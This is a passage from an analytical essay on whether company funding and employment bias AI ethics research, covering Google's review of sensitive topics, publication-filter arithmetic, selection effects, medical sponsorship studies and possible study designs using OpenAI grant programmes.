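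Google called the report "highly misleading", mainly because it counted work supported by any organisation that Google belonged to or had funded. Google also linked to three academics on the list who had argued against it on competition, net neutrality and privacy. It complained that the Campaign for Accountability, the group behind the project, would not name its corporate donors, of which only Oracle, a rival of Google, was publicly known. Oracle told Fortune (2017) that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this report", and the head of the Campaign for Accountability (2017) accused Google of deflecting blame.

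Oracle's funding was a good reason to check the list carefully. The academics on it did so within days, and the errors the project admitted affected only a handful of the 330 papers. Google's complaint about indirect funding is more serious because it applies to nearly half the list.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

There is much more direct evidence of what a company can do to its own employees' papers. In December 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had begun an extra review of research on "sensitive topics", apparently that June. They based their account on internal webpages, correspondence, drafts and interviews with staff.

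Google already checked papers for trade secrets. The new procedure asked researchers to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. There were dozens of these subjects, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems like the one that chooses YouTube videos. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version, they instead say that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content, and they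 removed all references to Google's products.

The published paper did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it, for reasons Reuters could not determine. A study based on affiliations would therefore miss Google's involvement. If the study also compared the papers' stances towards companies, it could count this softened paper as independent and make the independent group look milder.

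In another case, one source said company reviewers had the authors tone down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. The published paper still says that the authors had to correct inaccurate translations.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said earlier that month that Google supported AI ethics research and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. He also said Google was improving its review process, because too many checks could become cumbersome. Margaret Mitchell, who was still at Google, said blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

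Nobody knows how many cases there were beyond the three reported among more than 200 papers. Reporters hear about the cases that upset someone enough to talk, and are less likely to hear about a researcher who saw a topic on the list and chose another.

The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led Timnit Gebru and Google to part ways, happened at the same time. Gebru says she had questioned an order not to publish it. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing work already under way to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but FAccT had not yet published the paper when she left.

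Any reviewer might raise Dean's objection, and it may have had some merit. But an author can take a rejected paper to another journal, while an employee needs the company's permission to publish anywhere.

### How a publication filter works

A company can make its published research look mild even if its researchers are as critical as anyone else. Suppose a university and a company each complete 100 studies of AI products, and half of each institution's studies find a serious fault. The university publishes 80% of its studies whatever they find. The company publishes 80% of the studies that find no serious fault but only 40% of those that find one.

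| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that find a serious fault | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, published | 40 | 20 |
| Studies that find no serious fault | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, published | 40 | 40 |
| Share of published papers that report a fault | 50% | 33% |

If company reviewers also soften the wording of half of the 20 critical papers, only 10 of the company's 60 papers (17%) will still read as critical. Someone comparing the published papers would conclude that company researchers find fault a third as often as university researchers, although both found it equally often. Correcting this error would take drafts or a record of the studies that the company never published, not just a closer reading of the published papers.

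Choosing which results to publish can also make remedies look better than they are. Suppose a company tries ten useless measures against hate speech, and each has a one in twenty chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%, and the company can publish that one. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues suspect something similar of a Facebook paper that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook banned them during a surge in hate speech in 2020 that later subsided on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on a measure that failed. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they can't know what else Facebook tried.

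Leaks show that companies leave some critical research unpublished. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that included internal research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Later, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

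These cases all involve employees, whose papers need company approval. A professor with a Google grant can usually publish without asking Google, so these cases provide little evidence about most of the ties that the Abdallas counted.

### Faults that companies have published

Companies do publish unwelcome findings about AI, including about their own products. The longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020 was in OpenAI's paper introducing the language model GPT-3, at 4,337 words compared with a median of 138. The paper reported tests in which the model linked most occupations with men and was more likely to use words such as "terrorism" about Islam than about other religions.

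Google also published a paper in December 2020 showing that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. This was one of the three papers that Dave and Dastin investigated. One employee described a "long-haul" review with more than 100 emails. A draft had explained that such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the review, the authors kept the technical finding but removed this explanation, which was the part most useful to a regulator or a lawyer. A simple count of critical papers would include this one but would not show the removal.

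Company researchers also write critically about the industry as a whole. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* has nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and concludes that they often lack the training and organisational support to deal with ethical problems. But criticism of the whole industry is probably easier for an employer to accept than a paper about Microsoft alone would be.

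These examples show that company researchers can report serious problems, but not how often they do. A company that blocked half of its critical papers could still have published many.

### How academics deal with company interests

The pressure on university researchers is less direct. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics about it between May 2022 and March 2023 for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. The academics belonged to six university AI networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia.

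Some researchers said they had changed their research plans to match what companies wanted. Others kept their plans but described their work in ways that made it seem closer to a company's interests, or argued for a broader definition of AI that would include it. Several did not see company influence as a danger and were more worried that companies would lose interest, perhaps because publicity about AI had raised expectations too high.

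Much of the pressure came from governments and universities. Public funders rewarded research with practical uses and outside partners, and an academic's promotion could depend on bringing in companies. One humanities scholar described colleagues "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because money was available there and large companies said they needed ethicists. Another admitted to building a career around what could get funded, and said purely intellectual interests would have led to more traditional work.

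The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Berman and colleagues found some participants through other participants and studied networks that exist partly to bring universities and companies together. They also asked about research goals and careers in general, so the answers are better evidence of which questions academics pursue than of whether they hold back criticism.

A future comparison of stance would probably use publicly funded papers as its independent group. If public funders also push academics towards companies, that group is not free of company influence, and the comparison could understate the effect of company links. If academics only redescribe their work, a reader or a language model could wrongly judge a paper to be friendly to companies because its grant summary or abstract is.

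## What a correlation can and cannot show about bias

Suppose a study found that 30% of company-linked AI ethics papers criticised companies, compared with 50% of other AI ethics papers. Company money might have caused the 20-point gap, but the same gap could appear even if no company tie had ever changed what a researcher wrote.

### Where a gap can come from

People worry that a correlation between company funding and milder criticism reflects influence, as when a professor with a Google grant leaves out a harsh paragraph or never starts the project that would have led to it. The correlation could also come from selection, if professors who already hold mild views are the ones who get grants. Differences between disciplines can contribute too. Company researchers are mostly computer scientists, so a comparison with whole universities, like the one Ahmed and colleagues made, compares them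 partly with lawyers and philosophers.

Elite universities confound any comparison of citations between company-funded and unfunded papers, because they attract company grants and their papers would be widely cited anyway. Suppose 100 papers from elite universities average 60 citations each, and 100 from elsewhere average 20. Companies fund 30 of the elite papers and 10 of the others, and the money has no effect on citations. The funded papers will still average 50 citations and the unfunded ones 37.5.

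Access to data could shift a gap in either direction. An academic who works with a platform may learn from its logs that a suspected harm is rare, and write a milder paper because the evidence is better. But the available data also limit which studies people can do. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that many experiments on social media ask people to take a short break from a platform. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a few weeks away are unlikely to reverse it, so a careful experiment can find little harm even when there is a lot. If a company holds back its employees' critical papers, the papers it does publish will be milder than its researchers are.

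Analysts usually deal with such problems by comparing similar researchers, such as computer scientists at similar universities in the same year. This works for anything settled before the funding or affiliation began, but adjusting for topic can backfire. If a grant leads a researcher to switch from studying a platform's design to studying its users, comparing only within each topic will remove the influence the study was supposed to measure. A careful study would report the gap with and without an adjustment for topic.

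### How selection can shift a field

In a hypothetical field of 200 researchers, each writes one paper a year. Half criticise companies in 60% of their papers, and the other half in 20%. A company gives grants to 10 researchers from the first group and 40 from the second, and nobody changes how they write.

| | Often critical | Seldom critical | Papers | Critical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded researchers | 10 | 40 | 50 | 14 (28%) |
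| Other researchers | 90 | 60 | 150 | 66 (44%) |
| Whole field | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the company's choice of whom to fund. That choice can do harm even though everyone still writes what they think, because grants pay for students and equipment. If the grants double the output of the 50 funded researchers, the field publishes 250 papers, of which 94 are critical, and the critical share of the literature falls from 40% to 37.6%.

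The shift can also continue after the funding ends. Suppose the next 200 researchers learn their approach from the present ones, and people who publish twice as much train twice as many students. Only 88 of them will be of the often critical kind, so 37.6% of the new group's papers will be critical even if the company stops its grants. If it keeps funding a tenth of the often critical researchers and two-fifths of the others, the share of critical papers drops to 33% by the third generation.

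In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use a computer simulation to study this process, which they call industrial selection. They start from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, A and B. Treatment A works 50% of the time and B 45%, but the researchers don't know this. In each round, they test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

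Holman and Bruner add three features to make the community more realistic:

- Researchers differ in productivity, starting with between 50 and 100 trials per round.
- They differ in method, so the same treatment appears to succeed more often for some than for others. One might count a steadier heartbeat as a success, and another only survival.
- In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and the most productive researchers are the most likely to be copied.

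A company that sells B then looks for researchers whose methods make B look better than it is. In the main simulations, it funds anyone for whom B appears to work more than 48% of the time, three percentage points above the true rate, and pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round. The funding doesn't change what these researchers believe or how they work, but it gives them more successors and gives their colleagues more of their results to learn from.

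The funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants reduced that likelihood further. When everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to pick out, so industrial selection did not occur. But variety in methods made the community less reliable even without company money, so the company did not cause all the errors.

Surprisingly, merit-based public funding made the research community less accurate in Holman and Bruner's model. They added a public agency that supported everyone who ran at least about 75 trials per round. A researcher with 60 trials of their own and 20 funded by the company would qualify, so the company's favourites often got money from both. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity, its money helped considerably.

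Holman and Bruner took the idea from a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent fatal heart attacks, but he warned that the available drugs could make matters worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs. The quicker method slowly became the default, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

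Morganroth used much the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his mind. The mistakes made in cardiology did not require anyone to be corrupt.

The case and the simulation are good evidence that industrial selection can happen, but neither can show how common it is. Selection is also easier for the simulated company, because it knows exactly how much each researcher's method favours its product. AI companies know nearly as much, since a professor's earlier papers are public. Mohamed Abdalla describes grant committees that sincerely prefer proposals matching their own outlook, which would be industrial selection. The model also assumes a single right answer, which fits AI ethics less well. A literature with fewer critical papers is not necessarily less accurate, because some criticism is wrong.

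### How hidden ties shrink a gap

Selection can create a gap where there was no influence. Missing data on company ties can hide a gap that exists.

Suppose 50 of 100 papers have a company tie, and that 30% of the tied papers are critical, compared with 50% of the untied ones. The true gap is 20 points. If a study finds only half of the ties, it counts 25 papers as tied, and on average 30% of those are critical. It counts the other 75 as independent, including 25 with hidden ties. Those 75 include 25 critical papers without ties and an average of 7.5 with hidden ties, so about 43% are critical. The measured gap is therefore about 13 points.

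The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of apparently independent papers that really are independent. Here that is 20 × 50/75, or 13.3 points. If 80 of the 100 papers had ties and half of those were hidden, only 20 of the 60 apparently independent papers would be independent, and the measured gap would shrink to less than 7 points. Assuming that half the ties are found may also be optimistic. Among editors of social media papers, only 14% of the years of company funding appeared in public records.

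This calculation assumes that papers with hidden ties are critical as often as papers with visible ones, which may be wrong. If 40% of papers with visible ties and 20% of those with hidden ties were critical, the tied papers would still average 30%, but the measured gap would vanish, because papers with and without visible ties would both be 40% critical. If the two rates were swapped, the gap would grow to 27 points. A study that relies on acknowledgements could therefore miss a real difference or exaggerate it.

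Some forms of dependence on companies are so common that few researchers without them are left for comparison. In their sample of language research, Aitken and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 academic papers used a pre-trained model, one already trained on a large body of text. Companies produce nearly all such models. If relying on them influences research, it influences company and university researchers alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

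### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades and can compare results directly, because many trials address the same question about the same drug. The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

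The results are risk ratios, where 1 means no difference between sponsored and other studies. If half of the other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% range | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
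| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

The figures on harm are too imprecise to be useful. The last two rows matter more for AI research. Sponsored studies were at least as well conducted by the usual standards, and better at blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment). Yet their conclusions matched their results less often, a problem that a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

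Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. Their comparison cannot establish that sponsorship is the cause, because companies may simply test more promising drugs. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Cochrane's page still showed the 2017 version of the review in August 2026, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites the review's figure for conclusions.

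A later review that shares an author with the Cochrane one, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), is less clear-cut. It examined how large an effect each trial reported, not just whether the trial favoured the product. Across eight studies covering 2,725 trials, it found no statistically significant link with commercial funding overall. But trials in which the funder was likely to have influenced the work exaggerated the treatment's effect by an average of 12% (3–21%). Commercial funding by itself showed no such exaggeration. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this split in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they want others to confirm it. If it holds, a company's control over a study matters more than its money, and counts that treat an unrestricted gift and a company veto over publication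 as the same kind of tie combine two different things.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) is the best attempt to remove selection. It compared trials of identical combinations of psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

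Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. The choice of drugs can't explain this gap, because the drugs were the same. It does affect simple comparisons of sponsored and other trials, because companies chose stronger drugs to test and weaker ones to compare them with. Oostrom traced most of the 49% to publication bias, since trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little. The effect also shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005, which makes missing results easier to notice. Other rules changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

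Company sponsorship doesn't always go with larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without company money found larger benefits, even though 95% of the sponsored studies reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 75% of the others. Sponsored studies may have found smaller benefits because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs an accurate answer. AI companies may have the same motive when they test a model before release.

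The evidence so far concerns results, but what the AI studies have measured is closer to which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies from medicine and other fields and found that companies tended to favour questions that could lead to products. Internal documents showed that some industries also used research topics to support their legal and policy positions. The preference for marketable topics resembles the technical focus that Ahmed and colleagues found in company papers on responsible AI.

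### How far the comparison with medicine goes

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the medical comparisons are possible because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials within an area are often similar enough to combine. AI ethics largely lacks both conditions, because its funding statements are patchy and its papers seldom address the same question.

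The funder's stake in the result also differs. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product. Google may fund a professor whose fairness research never mentions Google, which gives the company less reason to care about the result. The ratio of 1.34 therefore cannot be applied to AI papers. The effect could be smaller because so much AI research is far from any product. It could equally be larger, because drug companies must register their trials and a regulator examines their data, while most AI research has neither safeguard.

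The mechanisms transfer to AI research better than the numbers do. Selective publication requires only that a company control what gets published, and AI companies have that control over their employees' papers. Companies can also choose to measure outcomes that favour them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe a study by Twitter, now X, of notes that users attach to misleading posts. The study measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring the total effect on sharing would have led to a very different conclusion.

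### Designs that could isolate influence

Aitken and colleagues write that corporate capture is extremely difficult to prove without either evidence of intent, which often comes from lawsuits, or a counterfactual, a way to tell what would have happened without the company. Two kinds of study could supply at least part of that counterfactual for individual researchers.

A study could follow the same authors before and after their first company grant. This would remove the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as discipline, training and long-held opinions. The study would also need a comparison group, because views can shift across a whole field. If the share of critical papers fell from 40% to 35% among funded authors but rose from 40% to 50% among similar unfunded authors, the estimated effect of funding would be a drop of 15 percentage points, not 5.

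The history of the heart drugs shows how this design could mislead. Winkle began with company funding, then found signs of deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. A study that followed only people who kept their funding would leave him out and make company money look more harmful to independence than it was. Morganroth's papers would show no change, although the money behind his method helped to mislead cardiologists. Some academics may also soften their work before they apply for a grant, so their "before" papers would already show some of the influence.

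The second design compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If a panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds those above 80, an applicant with 81 is probably much like one with 79, and luck largely decides which of them gets the money. Later differences between the two groups are therefore good evidence of the grant's effect. But it is hard to find enough people near the line. With one paper per applicant, a study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of critical papers from 50% to 30%, and about 385 in each group for the same chance of detecting a drop to 40%.

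Either design still needs a fair measure of critical stance, which blind coding would supply. At least two readers would separately judge each paper's stance after its names, affiliations and acknowledgements had been removed. Some papers would still be identifiable, for instance because they describe data that only Meta could have. The readers would also need to know the field well and read more than the abstract, since someone who read only the abstract of the Twitter study would not notice the problem with its timing. A language model could read far more papers, but it might recognise famous ones even without the names, and using OpenAI's model to decide which papers are critical of OpenAI would create a conflict of interest. Blind coding prevents readers' suspicions from affecting the results but does not address selection, so it has to be combined with one of the other designs.

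None of the studies of AI or social media research described so far used a before-and-after or narrow-miss comparison, though someone may have tried one elsewhere in technology research. They also did not compare the critical stance of papers with and without company ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues probably have the most suitable data because they recorded the year of each tie, but they used the dates mainly to decide which ties the journals' rules covered.

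A simpler study could test for selection by coding what researchers published before their first company grant and comparing it with the work of colleagues who never got one. If the future grantees' work was already milder, companies were choosing like-minded people, or people who worked on less contentious subjects. The study would need public papers and a reliable date for each grant, but no cooperation from companies.

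### Could OpenAI's grants provide a test?

Companies hold the records needed for a narrow-miss study, which would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. A new grant programme could make such a study possible. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for independent research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. Applications closed on 6 October, and successful applicants were due to hear by 13 November.

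Several features would help a researcher study the programme itself. All the applicants proposed work on the same broad subject at about the same time. They had to submit short CVs and disclose relevant financial relationships, including industry funding, so OpenAI should have more information about their ties than any public database. Their earlier papers would show how critical they were before they applied.

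But the programme is too small to detect a large effect, which would take 90 projects. Grants can be as large as $1 million, so the money could run out after five projects, and even at $100,000 each it would fund only 50. The company also reviews applications as they arrive, using a panel of its own experts and advisers, and the call mentions no scores or fixed pass mark. Without those, nobody can tell who narrowly missed. An outside researcher would also need the names of rejected applicants, many of whom may never carry out the study they proposed.

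Selective publication could also distort the comparison, because OpenAI strongly encourages grantees to publish but does not require it. If researchers published critical projects less often, a comparison of published papers would mix the grant's effect on researchers with their choices about what to release. Every project must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. Access to the final reports would largely solve the publication problem for the winners, but rejected applicants won't write any.

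OpenAI is unusually open about what it wants in its selection criteria. The panel considers how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, and may prefer work that involves ChatGPT. This selects projects by topic, though it could also bring more scrutiny of ChatGPT. The panel also considers whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies, which should discourage it from choosing people for their mild views. Outsiders can't check how the panel weighs these criteria unless it publishes its reasons.

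Including OpenAI's earlier programme, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), would enlarge the sample. It offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries. The rejected applicants would provide a large comparison group, but the number of winners would still limit what the comparison could detect. Selecting winners by lottery would provide a better test than using a pass mark. If a panel found 60 proposals worth funding but had money for only 20, it could choose the 20 at random and let outside researchers follow all 60. Several companies would probably have to pool their programmes to get a large enough sample.

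OpenAI's free subscriptions involve much larger numbers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published by the company in November 2026, announced 50,000 new grants of free access to ChatGPT for academics, awarded first come, first served. If the places run out, the people who applied just before and just after should be very similar, and there could be thousands in each group. A study comparing them would need application times from OpenAI. It would also have to account for unsuccessful applicants who bought a subscription or got one in a later round, and only a few of the applicants will write about AI companies. A free subscription is a small favour, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that a grant that pays for a laboratory has none.
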